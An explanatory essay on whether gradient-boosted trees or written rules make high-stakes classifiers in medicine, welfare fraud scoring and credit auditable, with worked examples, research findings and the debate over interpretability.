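# Written rules, boosted trees and auditability in high-stakes classification

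## How written rules and boosted trees reach a decision

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into categories using recorded facts about them. Hospitals use classifiers to identify patients who may soon deteriorate, lenders use them on loan applications, and welfare agencies use them to choose whom to investigate. In most of these settings, the system either flags a case or leaves it alone. People can write the conditions for flagging a case themselves, or have an algorithm find them in records of past cases. When the records form a table, with a row for each person and a column for each feature (age, income, blood pressure), the algorithm is often gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. XGBoost is the best-known implementation. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, counted it in 17 of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle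 described on its blog in 2015. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, still calls boosted trees the dominant approach for data in tables.

People disagree about whether to rely on such a model for decisions about patients or benefit claims. Some practitioners call boosted trees auditable, meaning someone other than the builder can examine the model against a stated standard. Others answer that a documented rule gives more accountability because an identifiable person chose it, must justify it, and must correct it if it proves wrong.

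### Thresholds and decision boundaries

Most classifiers first compute a number for each case and then flag the case if the number passes a threshold. The threshold is chosen separately from the rest of the model and can greatly change the system's behavior. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* sets the threshold of an XGBoost model for emergency patients at a probability of 0.106. Among 553 patients, the model raised 147 alerts, 105 of them false, and missed 22 of the 64 patients who went on to have a critical outcome. The septic-shock model in *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction* used the conventional threshold of 0.5 and produced more missed cases than false alarms, 2,351 against 590. Its builders suggest a lower threshold for screening.

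A threshold can also be based on rank. Between 2017 and 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a boosted model to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. According to *Methodology*, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports' account of its analysis of the model, officials ranked every recipient in the city and referred the top 10 percent. With a threshold like this, a person's chance of being investigated also depends on everyone else's scores.

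Each case can be represented as a point, with one axis for each feature. The decision boundary separates the points the classifier flags from those it does not. Once the threshold is set, the boundary determines every decision, so two systems with the same boundary decide every case the same way, even if one is a sentence on a ward wall and the other is a file of ten thousand numbers. Much of the argument about auditing is over how an outsider can find out where the boundary lies.

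### Rules, scorecards and single trees

The simplest written rules are if-then rules. *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection* tested several if-then tools for maternity patients. MEWC triggers an alert when any single reading is beyond its limit, while MEOWS requires one markedly abnormal reading or two mildly abnormal ones.

A point scorecard gives points for each reading and flags the patient when the total reaches a threshold. A card might give 2 points for a respiratory rate of 24 breaths a minute, 2 for an oxygen saturation of 93 percent and 1 for a fast pulse. If the threshold is 5, those readings together set off an alert that none of them would set off alone. Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues (2021) explain in *Detecting Deteriorating Patients in the Hospital* that the designers of hospital cards wanted staff to be able to work out the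 total at the bedside from paper charts. As a result, these cards ignore trends over time and make no allowance for patients whose readings are always abnormal. Welfare agencies have also used scorecards. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* concerns a Dutch card for welfare fraud that produced risk scores for hundreds of thousands of people.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) applied the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a public scorecard, to 362,926 hospital stays. A threshold of 5 points produced an alert in 31.8 percent of stays and caught 84.2 percent of those in which the patient died on the ward or went from it to intensive care. At 7 points the figures fell to 14.2 and 67.3 percent. A boosted model, eCART, caught almost the same share as NEWS at 5 points (83.8 percent) with alerts in only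 20.3 percent of stays. Some of the paper's authors have ties to eCART's vendor, but the gap is large, and gaps like this are why hospitals use boosted trees. More complex models do not always do better, though, and in the same comparison NEWS outperformed the Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary AI model.

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Each case follows one path to an end point, or leaf, which supplies the answer. A single tree is therefore a set of if-then rules, one per leaf, and exactly one rule applies to each case. A person can draw a tree or an algorithm can learn it, and anyone can follow it if it is small. However, one tree is usually too weak to be of practical use, according to XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, so boosting adds up the outputs of many trees.

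### How a boosted model computes its score

In a boosted model the leaves hold numbers instead of answers. Every case passes through every tree, lands in one leaf of each, and collects that leaf's value. The sum is the score:

score = starting value + leaf value from tree 1 + leaf value from tree 2 + … + leaf value from the last tree

The score is in log-odds. If p is the probability of the outcome, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the logistic function turns the score back into a probability:

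p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and higher scores correspond to higher probabilities. The starting value is the score every case would get if there were no trees. Since version 2.0, XGBoost has estimated this value from the training data unless the user sets it, according to its *Intercept* documentation.

Training works by repeated correction. The algorithm begins with the starting value alone and computes, for each past patient, the gap between what happened (1 for a deterioration, 0 for none) and the probability that the model gives so far. It then grows a tree that sorts patients by these gaps, so that patients whose risk the model has put too low tend to fall into different leaves from those whose risk it has put too high. Trying every possible tree would take far too long. The algorithm instead starts from a single leaf, compares possible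 cuts on the features, keeps the cut that most reduces the total error, and repeats. For a yes-or-no outcome, Chen and Guestrin's general formula for the best value of a leaf comes down to

leaf value = (sum of the gaps in the leaf) / (sum of p(1 − p) in the leaf + λ)

where λ is a constant that pulls leaf values toward zero.

Suppose that 40 past patients reach a leaf, that the model so far gives each a probability of 0.2, and that 16 of them deteriorated. The predicted total was 8, so the gaps sum to 8. The other sum is 40 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 6.4, and with λ at 1 the leaf value is 8 / 7.4, or about 1.08. The algorithm multiplies this value by a learning rate, 0.3 by default in XGBoost, and adds the result, about 0.32, to each patient's log-odds. This raises their predicted probability from 0.20 to about 0.26. The proportion who deteriorated was 0.40, so later trees have to make up the remaining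 difference. Some models use a much lower learning rate. The sepsis model for older adults in *Analysis and implications of validation results* has a rate of 0.01 and 300 trees.

Once a tree has joined the model, its leaf values stay fixed, as Krishnamoorthy stresses, and each later tree corrects the sum of those before it. An auditor therefore cannot read a leaf value alone as the risk of the patients in that leaf, because it is an adjustment to a running total. The treatment of missing data also matters to an auditor. Chen and Guestrin gave every split a default direction, learned from the training records, for cases where the value is missing. A patient whose oxygen saturation nobody measured still gets a score, by a route that no person chose. Someone writing a rule has to decide what happens to that patient or leave a visible gap in the rule.

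### A hospital example

Consider an invented hospital, with numbers that have no clinical standing. Its written rule flags a patient if the respiratory rate is at least 25 or the oxygen saturation is at most 91. Its boosted model starts at −1.5, a probability of 0.18, and has three trees:

- Tree 1 gives +1.4 if the rate is at least 25, and −0.4 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives, if saturation is below 94, +0.9 for patients aged 65 or over and +0.3 for younger ones. If saturation is 94 or more it gives −0.3.
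- Tree 3 gives, if the rate is at least 22, +0.8 when saturation is below 92 and +0.2 otherwise. If the rate is below 22 it gives −0.2.

The hospital flags patients who score above 0. A patient aged 70 with a rate of 26 and a saturation of 93 scores −1.5 + 1.4 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.0, a probability of 0.73, so the model flags the patient. If the rate were 24, tree 1 would give −0.4 and the score would be −0.8, a probability of 0.31, so the model would not flag the patient. The written rule gives the same result in both cases.

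A model with three trees has few enough possible scores to list them all. Where age affects the score, the first number is for patients aged 65 or over and the second is for younger patients.

| Respiratory rate | Saturation 94 or more | Saturation 92–93 | Saturation 91 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 22 | −2.4 | −1.2 / −1.8 | −1.2 / −1.8 |
| 22–24 | −2.0 | −0.8 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −0.8 |
| 25 or more | −0.2 | 1.0 / 0.4 | 1.6 / 1.0 |

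The table shows the decision boundary, which can't be read from any single tree. The model flags a patient exactly when the rate is at least 25 and saturation is below 94. The written rule uses "or", but the model in effect requires both conditions. The rule therefore flags some patients the model doesn't, such as one with a rate of 30 and a saturation of 97, or one with a rate of 20 and a saturation of 88. Age changes the score by 0.6 whenever saturation is below 94, but at the current threshold it never changes a decision. If the hospital flagged scores above −0.3 instead, the model would flag everyone with a rate of 25 or more, and also patients aged 65 or over with a rate of 22 to 24 and a saturation of 91 or less. This small change to the threshold would make age affect some decisions, even though the trees would stay the same.

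Respiratory rate already appears at two thresholds, 25 in tree 1 and 22 in tree 3, and saturation appears at 94 and 92. To find the respiratory rate at which the model's score becomes concerning, a reader has to look at both trees and add their outputs.

### From three trees to five hundred

Rotterdam's model used 315 inputs, some of them case workers' subjective assessments, and had 500 trees of up to nine questions each, or as many as 4,500 questions in total. *rotterdam risk scores*, the page of a developer who put the working model online, shows one of the trees. In that tree, a person who had a first child before the age of 17.5, had lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days and had fewer than 4.5 "appointment writeups with unique results" reaches a leaf value of 0.0066 after some further questions. A step of that size in log-odds changes a probability by less than 0.2 percentage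 points. The person's result is the sum of 500 such steps, one from each tree.

The same page shows one case as text. It lists more than 150 conditions, each beginning with "Because", and then the final figure of 0.6661. Days at the current address appear again, now with cuts at 2,732 and 21,300.5. The list does not give the amount that each condition added. A table like the hospital's is not practical here. The hospital's trees have 2, 3 and 3 leaves, which allows 18 combinations, and 5 of those are impossible because their conditions contradict one another (no rate is both above 25 and below 22). A tree with nine questions has ten leaves, so 500 such trees allow 10^500 combinations before contradictions are removed. Contradictions rule out most of them, but too many remain to list.

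Krishnamoorthy tried to measure the burden by counting the split conditions a reviewer must read in a whole model. Across twelve datasets, nearly all of them medical, XGBoost models averaged 1,773 conditions, ranging from 211 to 9,608. Krishnamoorthy was proposing a rival method, and the count measures how much there is to read, not how hard each line is to understand. Still, it suggests that Rotterdam's model was not unusual.

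The score a hospital model displays can also be far from a probability. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, trained the current version of eCART on 97 features, after removing uneventful records until half of those left ended in a deterioration. They then rescaled the output to run from 0 to 100. A score of 93 or more counts as moderate risk. In their retrospective test, only 9.0 percent of such scores preceded a death on the ward or a move to intensive care within 24 hours, so reading 93 as a percentage would overstate the risk about tenfold.

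### Written rules and learned rules

"Rule-based" can mean that people chose the conditions, thresholds or weights, which is what "written rules" means from here on. It can also mean only that the model has the form of rules, whatever their source. Every path through a boosted tree is an if-then rule in this looser sense, and Chen and Guestrin write of "the decision rules in the trees".

Several methods are designed to learn compact rules from data. RuleFit extracts candidate rules from a tree ensemble and keeps a weighted selection. CORELS and Bayesian rule lists produce an ordered list in which the first matching rule decides the case. Sparse scoring systems learn a scorecard with small whole-number points. Learned rules can be short. In Krishnamoorthy's count, RuleFit averaged 78 conditions, compared with 1,773 for XGBoost. But they can still be difficult to interpret. Ten or twenty RuleFit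 rules may apply to the same patient, some raising the score and others lowering it. In an ordered list, the fifth rule has to be read together with the four above it, because it applies only when none of them match.

A card that gives 3 points for a respiratory rate of 25 looks the same whether a committee chose the 3 or an algorithm fitted it, but the justification for the number differs. In a written rule, the 3 rests on somebody's reason, which may be a bad one and may not have been recorded. A learned rule uses 3 because that number reduced the error on a certain set of records, so the next question is where those records came from. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since committees look at data and modelers choose which features to include. But evidence that short models are easy to read does not show that people, rather than algorithms, should write them, and people on both sides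 tend to treat the two claims as the same.

### Four meanings of "transparent"

Much of the quarrel over whether boosted trees are transparent comes from the word, which covers at least four separate things.

Access means that an outsider can obtain the model, and preferably the code and training data too. Lighthouse Reports needed nearly two years to get this in Rotterdam, and no other city among the dozens it approached gave as much. Readability means that a person can follow the whole calculation without a second tool. A reader can follow the hospital's written rule at a glance and its three-tree model with pencil and paper. Explanation of a single decision means telling the patient or claimant why they received it. For the written rule, the explanation is the condition that applied. For a boosted model, it usually comes from a separate method, such as SHAP values, which divide the difference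 between one prediction and a reference prediction among the features. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must justify the decisions, and that others can make that person or body correct them.

The technical literature mostly divides readability into several kinds. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes understanding the entire model, its individual components and the training algorithm, and treats explanations produced afterwards separately. Boosted trees do well on the training algorithm, which is public mathematics, and tolerably on components, since anyone can read one tree, but they fail on the entire model once there are hundreds of trees. One person can therefore call XGBoost transparent and another call it a black box, and both can be right. Published labels are also inconsistent. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable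 AI for Software Engineering* (2023) classes random forests, which are also sums over many trees, as inherently interpretable, alongside linear regression. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a person could not work out a decision in their head from a very large number of simple rules either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) complains that authors still treat interpretability as a single property.

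The four do not always occur together in practice. Anyone with a browser could run Rotterdam's model on the developer's page and look at all 500 trees, but that access did not make the model readable. The developer wanted to show how opaque it was and doubted that such a system could ever be satisfactorily explained. Conversely, an agency can keep a rule secret even if it is only two lines long and easy to read. A hospital can print its rule on the wall without anyone being accountable for it, if there is no record of why the number is 25 or who may change it. It could also use a model that no one can read but make a named committee accountable for it, with a duty to review every missed deterioration and the power to switch the model off.

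### The four positions

Disagreements about these systems tend to be about which kind of transparency is indispensable. Some people think boosted trees are already auditable, because every threshold and leaf value is stored in a file that an auditor can use to recompute any decision and test as many cases as necessary. Others think high-stakes decisions call for models that learn from data but that people can read, such as a short rule list or an explainable boosting machine, which restricts boosting to one curve per feature plus selected pairs of features. Advocates of written rules think people should choose the conditions and document their reasons, so that someone is accountable for each threshold before it is applied to a patient or claimant. Still others think the form of the model matters less than whether someone tests it on real cases, monitors its errors and gives the people it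 affects a way to contest the result.

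## The case that boosted trees are auditable

People who hold this position point out that a trained boosted model is a finite file of thresholds and leaf values. Scoring involves no randomness, so the same record always gets the same score, and anyone who has the file can recompute it, even by hand. In 2026 an auditor can run a 2019 record through the 2019 model again, whereas a case worker may not remember why they picked out a claimant in 2019.

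On this view, the number of trees matters less than it seems, because auditors seldom read everything they audit. An accountant checks a large company's books by recomputing totals and tracing a sample of entries back to source documents. Similarly, an auditor can recompute a boosted model's past decisions, trace individual cases through the trees, and vary one input at a time to see where the decision changes.

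To replay a case, the agency must keep the model file, the code that turned raw records into features, the threshold in force that day, and the input record exactly as it was. The record must preserve any gaps, because the trees learn which branch to follow when a value is missing. If the threshold is based on rank, like Rotterdam's top 10 percent, the auditor also needs the scores of everyone else on the list.

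Written rules can also be replayed, and more easily, so the argument for boosted trees is that an agency can have a learned model's accuracy and still replay its decisions. For a hospital, that accuracy can mean far fewer alerts, as eCART's results against the NEWS scorecard showed.

### A ranking for tax auditors

Michael Benesty, a tax lawyer and data scientist in France, created one of XGBoost's best-known audit tools. XGBoost's *CONTRIBUTORS.md* lists him as the creator of its interactive analysis module for the programming language R. Benesty worked in Deloitte's tax audit department, where he helped very large companies explain anomalies in their accounts. Finding the anomalies was fairly easy, but tax inspectors also wanted to know which variables had made an entry look suspicious. Benesty therefore added feature importance to XGBoost, shown as a sorted table and a bar chart.

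The table has three measures. Gain is how much splits on a feature reduced the model's training error, cover reflects how many cases those splits handled, and frequency is how often the trees used the feature. Benesty read gain first and treated the other two as supporting evidence. If round amounts and bookings on the last day of a quarter ranked high, the audit team could sample those entries first. If a type of VAT combined with certain supplier countries stood out, the team could ask for the invoices and customs papers. A high-ranking feature with no plausible tax explanation was a reason to check the data.

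In this kind of work the model suggests where to look, and people then examine the documents. An explanation must do more when the decision is about a patient or a claimant, because that person wants to know about their own case. A ranking of features describes the model as a whole. For the hospital's three-tree model, it could put respiratory rate above age, but it would not show that the model flags a patient only if the rate is high and saturation is also low. SHAP values give figures for a single case, but only relative to a reference prediction.

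### Comparing two cases tree by tree

Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, explains a single decision using only numbers already in the model. The first step is to list the case's leaf value from each tree. For the hospital's patient aged 70 with a respiratory rate of 26 and a saturation of 93, the list is (1.4, 0.9, 0.2). If the rate were 24, the list would be (−0.4, 0.9, 0.2). Luzio treats each list as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per tree.

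The score is the starting value plus the sum of the coordinates. Both cases have the same starting value, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

score of case B − score of case A = sum of (B's leaf value − A's leaf value) over the trees where A and B reach different leaves

Trees that send both cases to the same leaf add nothing to the difference between their scores. The two versions of the hospital patient reach different leaves only in tree 1, which contributes 1.4 − (−0.4) = 1.8, the entire gap between the scores of 1.0 and −0.8. The calculation does not require a second model, sampling or comparison with an average patient.

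An applicant can't act on an explanation given in terms of trees, so Luzio then restates it in terms of features. When two cases take different paths through a tree, Luzio assigns the tree's contribution to the feature used at the split where they first diverge. Luzio's main example is a rejected applicant for a home-equity credit line. The model has 300 trees and gave the applicant a probability of 0.151, against a threshold of 0.50. Luzio compares this applicant with an accepted one at 0.733, a gap of 2.734 in log-odds.

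| Feature | Rejected applicant | Accepted applicant | Trees | Contribution to gap | Effect of changing it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolving credit in use, % of limit | 81 | 0 | 75 | 2.260 | 1.110 |
| Age of oldest account, months | 85 | 160 | 16 | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| Average age of accounts, months | 38 | 74 | 14 | 0.182 | 0.291 |
| Installment accounts with a balance | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.029 |
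| Installment debt, % of original loan | missing | 84 | 11 | 0.045 | 0.013 |
| Total | | | 118 | 2.734 | |

Luzio describes such gaps as resting on "a handful of coordinates", but here they depend on 118 trees, 75 of them grouped under a single feature. The table is short because of this grouping. A reviewer who doubts the 2.260 can still ask for those 75 trees and check each one.

To test the accounting, Luzio gave a separate program the tables for 2,060 cases from five datasets, without the model or the training data. The program recovered the model's gap every time, with an error of at most 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding noise. Luzio correctly concludes that a compliance reviewer can check that the rows add up to the reported gap without access to the model. But the reviewer would need the model file to confirm that the numbers came from the model that rejected the applicant.

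The total is exact, but the division among features depends on Luzio's convention about the first separating question. In the hospital model, a patient of 70 with a rate of 20 and a saturation of 95 scores −2.4, and another of the same age with a rate of 26 and a saturation of 91 scores 1.6, a gap of 4.0. Tree 1 separates the patients on rate and contributes 1.8. Tree 2 separates them on saturation and contributes 1.2. Tree 3 contributes 1.0, all of which goes to rate because its first question is about rate. The table would therefore give rate 2.8 and saturation 1.2. Raising the first patient's rate to 26 would raise the score only to −0.2, because 0.6 of tree 3's contribution also requires a low saturation. A reader of the table might instead expect a score of 0.4, which would set off an alert.

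The same thing happens to the rejected applicant, whose log-odds are about −1.73 and have to reach 0. If the applicant paid off the whole revolving balance and changed nothing else, the score would rise by 1.110, to a probability of about 0.35, and the model would still reject them. Yet revolving credit's contribution is 2.260, which looks like more than enough to change the decision. Luzio prints both columns and explains the difference between them. A lender who sent out only the contributions would mislead people, even though the figures are correct.

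### Advice an applicant can follow

Luzio also uses the comparison to recommend changes. The method, COACH, picks an accepted applicant and advises the rejected one to match that applicant on the features in the table. The model accepted 96.7 percent of the altered profiles on home-equity credit and all of them on two other datasets, Taiwanese credit cards and American incomes.

Much of this advice is impossible to follow. To raise the average age of their accounts from 38 to 74 months, the applicant would have to have opened them three years earlier. Luzio labeled each feature by whether a person could change it, and in which direction, then reversed the impossible changes and ran the model again. Acceptance fell to 54.7 percent for home-equity credit, 8.7 percent for Taiwanese cards and 70.8 percent for incomes. Taking feasibility into account when choosing the accepted applicant raised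 the figures to 64.8, 31.5 and 75.2 percent. The average was 57.2 percent, and Luzio writes that nobody should deploy a method with that rate. Rival methods did worse on average, especially those that recommend only a few changes, because removing one impossible change leaves little of their advice. The true figures may be lower, because Luzio counted doubtful features as changeable.

More important for audits, Luzio also found that the success rate before the feasibility test hardly changed when the method used an arbitrary accepted applicant instead of a carefully ranked one (at least 96.5 percent, against at least 96.7). A lender can therefore explain one rejection with many different tables, all exact, depending on which accepted applicant it picks for comparison, so an auditor would want to know how it picks.

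### Forcing the score to move in one direction

The applicant's table also shows that a second installment account with a balance slightly raises the chance of acceptance. There may be a sensible reason, or the model may have picked up a chance pattern in the data. A designer who thinks more debt should never help can rule this out before training by setting a monotone constraint, which prevents the score from falling, or from rising, as a chosen feature increases. XGBoost's documentation page *Monotonic Constraints* explains that users can constrain any feature by adding one setting.

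XGBoost's source file *split_evaluator.h* shows how this works. Suppose the algorithm is considering a cut at a respiratory rate of 22, and the hospital requires that the score never fall as the rate rises. The algorithm computes the value that each side of the cut would get. If patients with lower rates would get the higher value, the code sets the benefit of the cut to minus infinity, so the algorithm never chooses it. If the values are in the right order, say −0.2 and +0.4, the cut is allowed. Their midpoint, 0.1, then becomes a ceiling for every later leaf on the low side and a floor for every later leaf on the high side. If a later leaf's value would break its limit, the code sets the value to the limit.

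The constraint therefore holds for every possible patient. Two patients who are identical except for their respiratory rates follow the same path through a tree unless a question about respiratory rate separates them. From there, the patient with the lower rate gets at most the midpoint and the other gets at least the midpoint. The patient with the higher rate therefore never scores lower in any tree, or in the sum of the trees. An auditor who distrusts the training code can check the finished trees one at a time.

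The midpoint rule is stricter than necessary. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) gives an example for LightGBM, another boosting library that used the same rule. The first cut gives values of 0.3 and 0.6, so the ceiling on the low side is 0.45. A group on that side whose correct value is 0.7 then gets 0.45, although tracking the limits more carefully could allow 0.7 without breaking the constraint.

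Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much accuracy monotonicity constraints lose on five credit datasets with three boosting libraries. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter. Constraints lowered AUC by about 0.1 percent on a dataset of more than a million loans, and by 2.4 percent on average for Polish company bankruptcies, where 41 of the 64 features were constrained. The bankruptcy model's probabilities worsened more, as their mean squared error rose by about 13 percent. A lender with a large loan portfolio therefore loses very little accuracy, but a smaller dataset with many constraints needs its own test.

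A monotone constraint is a small written rule inside a learned model, and whoever chooses its direction can record why. Koklev gave an economic reason for each constraint and left features unconstrained where the evidence was mixed. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018) instead took the directions from correlations in the training data, which leaves an auditor with no independent reason to examine. A person can also choose a bad constraint. Very slow breathing is dangerous too, but under the hospital's constraint a patient taking 6 breaths a minute could never score higher than an otherwise identical patient taking 16.

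Some defenders of boosted trees defend only constrained models. Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, count monotone boosted trees as interpretable, but describe unconstrained ones as difficult to interpret and potentially unsafe where lives are at stake. Hall and Gill worked for H2O.ai, whose software trains monotone models. The paper's classification is generous, because a monotone constraint fixes only the direction of a feature's effect. The size of the effect and its interactions with other features remain as complicated as in an unconstrained model. The 2018 model had constraints on its features and allowed trees up to 15 questions deep.

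### Rewriting shallow trees as curves and tables

Limiting the depth of the trees does more for readability. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, use functional ANOVA, which writes a model as a constant, plus a curve for each feature, plus a table for each pair of features, and so on:

score = constant + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k) + …

Each leaf depends on one feature in a tree of depth 1 and on at most two in a tree of depth 2, because the path to a leaf has no more splits than the tree's depth. Every leaf value therefore belongs to a curve for one feature or a table for two, and adding up the values in each curve and table gives the whole model exactly.

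The hospital's trees have a depth of at most 2, so the method covers them completely. In tree 3, every patient with a rate of 22 or more gets at least 0.2, whatever their saturation. That 0.2 can go into the curve for respiratory rate, which leaves an extra 0.6 for patients whose saturation is also below 92. After the same step for tree 2, the score is the sum of these parts:

- Starting value: −1.5.
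- Respiratory rate: −0.6 below 22, −0.2 from 22 to 24, and +1.6 at 25 or more.
- Saturation: +0.3 below 94, and −0.3 at 94 or more.
- Saturation and age: +0.6 if saturation is below 94 and the patient is 65 or over.
- Respiratory rate and saturation: +0.6 if the rate is at least 22 and saturation is below 92.

This gives the same score as the three trees for every patient, and it reads much like a scorecard. Respiratory rate now has one curve, so a reader no longer has to combine two trees. A respiratory rate of 25 or more brings the total to +0.1, and the decision then depends on saturation.

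Other exact versions exist, because the 0.2 could have stayed in the table. To get a single version, Yang and colleagues require every row and column of a pair table to average zero. Their algorithm subtracts the averages from the table, adds them to the curves, and repeats until nothing changes. Whoever runs it must still choose whether to weight cells equally or by the number of people in them. This choice changes the shape of the curves but not the scores, so two auditors could plot different but correct curves for the same model.

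Readability also depends on the number of curves and pair tables. Rotterdam's 315 inputs form 49,455 possible pairs, of which 500 trees of depth 2 could use up to 1,000. On Taiwanese credit-card data with 18 features, a depth-2 XGBoost model decomposed into 18 curves and an average of 93 pair tables. Yang and colleagues reduced one such model to 15 curves and 24 tables by adding constraints, dropping minor effects and refitting the rest. The refitted model is a new one, so its plots describe a lender's decisions only if the lender uses it in place of the original.

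Shallow trees can be nearly as accurate as deeper ones. On the same data, AUC was 0.772 at depth 1, 0.774 at depth 2 and 0.776 at depth 3, and these differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On hourly bicycle rentals, however, error was 0.662 with single-feature curves, 0.413 at depth 2 and 0.395 at depth 5. Modeling pairs of features was essential there, but greater depth added little.

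At depth 3 the credit model already had about 265 three-way effects, and Yang and colleagues stop there because the arrays for larger interactions become too big. Deeper models are usually approximated instead. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) reproduced the predictions of four kinds of model from single-feature curves and pairwise effects alone, with an R² above 0.8 on every dataset. An R² of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variation in predictions unexplained, which could easily change the decision in a case near the threshold.

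### Noise, sudden jumps and missing reasons

Scott Zoldi, chief analytics officer of the credit-scoring company FICO, thinks boosted trees should never be used in deployed models. In FICO's *Data Science Tropes*, Zoldi argues that "Gradient Boosting Amplifies Model Risk" because some of the errors that later trees correct are noise, so the model learns peculiarities of small groups. For example, a fraud ring may have cases in both the training and test data, which makes the model look better than it is. Zoldi also objects to sudden jumps in the score, and gives the example of a decision tree in which raising a foreign payment from $123.56 to $123.57 moves the fraud score from 200 to 900. Adding many trees together then loses the readability of a single tree.

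FICO sells scoring products, and the article's page invites readers to ask about them, so the article's evidence deserves a close look. Its evidence for overfitting is a chart of one unnamed boosted model that did much worse on new data than in training. The article also wrongly states that nobody can control monotonicity in tree ensembles. The credit-card model with monotone constraints dates from 2018, before RTInsights' *FICO’s Scott Zoldi Talks Data Scientist Cowboys and Responsible AI* (June 2020) reported Zoldi's criticism of XGBoost.

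The objection to jumps also applies to written rules. The hospital's rule gives no alert at a respiratory rate of 24 but gives one at 25. In a boosted model, one tree usually moves the score very little, but many trees can cut at the same value. A constraint on direction does not limit the size of the jump when they do. An auditor can at least find every possible jump, because the cuts are all in the file.

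Zoldi's point about noise is harder to answer. A model that has learned a chance pattern in its training data will reproduce it exactly, and Luzio's table will account for it to fifteen decimal places. Detecting the problem requires data from a later period or another place. Hall and colleagues used an exact explanation alongside a check of their boosted credit model's errors. The model relied too heavily on the customer's most recent repayment status, so it made large errors about people who had paid on time and then defaulted, or had paid late and then recovered. Hall and colleagues judged the model explainable but probably not trustworthy. Defenders of boosted trees can fairly count this as a successful audit, since an audit is supposed to find faults.

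A rejected applicant could still object that arithmetic is not a reason for the decision. They can see from the figure of 2.260 how much the difference in revolving credit contributed, but not why it should count so heavily against them. A defender of boosted trees can reply that checking a decision is separate from justifying it, and that an auditor who knows exactly what the model did can ask the lender to justify it. This reply works only if the lender has a justification. Training does not produce one, so the lender has to find it elsewhere, for instance in the recorded reason for a monotone constraint.

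The case for auditability also assumes that the people checking the model can use what they receive. Luzio calls the audit trail "verified, not validated" and reports no test with compliance officers. A useful test would give compliance officers these tables for models with planted faults and count how many of the faults they found.

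## The case for learned models that people can read

Compliance officers need tables like Luzio's only because nobody can follow a large boosted model directly. Some researchers would remove that need by having algorithms learn only models that a person can read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known argument for this position. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, uses "black box" both for models too complicated for anyone to understand and for models whose owners keep them secret. By this definition, a boosted model with 500 trees is a black box even if an auditor has the file.

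### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin's argument has five steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model that imitates it.
2. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the black box. An explanation that people use alongside a black box must therefore be wrong about it in some cases.
3. People can't tell whether the explanation they received is one of the wrong ones, so they can't rely on it or on the model.
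4. For data in tables with meaningful features, a readable model is often about as accurate as a black box.
5. High-stakes decisions should therefore use the readable model.

An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time misdescribes one decision in ten. Even when it agrees, it can give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The newsroom ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, included race as a feature, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, ProPublica's model would predict the scores well but misdescribe how COMPAS calculates them.

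The claim that explanations must be wrong holds for short accounts that try to imitate everything a complicated model does, but narrower statements about the model can be exactly correct. Luzio's tables give the exact gap between two scores, and a monotone constraint guarantees the direction of an input's effect for every possible patient, though neither could replace the model. A claimant can therefore get a correct answer from the model file about whether a lower income would have changed the decision, but a short account of how the system treats people in general will be wrong somewhere.

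Rudin also has practical objections to complicated models. A judge who knows something that is not in the database, such as that the crime was unusually brutal, can't tell how far to adjust a score without knowing what it already includes. Long questionnaires also lead to mistakes. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of defendants will have at least one error in their record.

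COMPAS is a poor stand-in for XGBoost, though. As Rudin notes, experts designed it without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if its owner published it. Its problems come from secrecy and from the number of questions it uses, so they are weak evidence about a boosted model that an auditor can open and run. The case against boosted trees depends mainly on the claim that a readable model would be about as accurate.

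### The Rashomon set

Rudin's reason for expecting such a model to exist is the Rashomon set, named after a film in which several witnesses give different accounts of one event. It contains every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one:

Rashomon set = all models whose error is at most (error of the best model + ε)

Here ε is a tolerance that someone chooses, such as one percentage point. Rudin suggests using boosted trees as the benchmark for the best model.

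The set is often large because data are limited and noisy. If a model classifies 80 percent of 1,000 test patients correctly, the standard error of that figure is about 1.3 percentage points, so the test can hardly distinguish it from a model that classifies 79 percent correctly. Rudin points out that very different algorithms, such as random forests and neural networks, often perform about equally well on the same data. If many varied functions fit well, some are probably close to simple functions, which then fit well too.

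The invented hospital's model shows what Rudin hopes to find. A rule that requires a respiratory rate of at least 25 and a saturation below 94 makes the same decision as the three trees for every patient, so it is equally accurate on any dataset. An algorithm that searches for short rules could have found it without growing any trees. At a threshold of −0.3, though, the equivalent rule would be longer and would have to include age.

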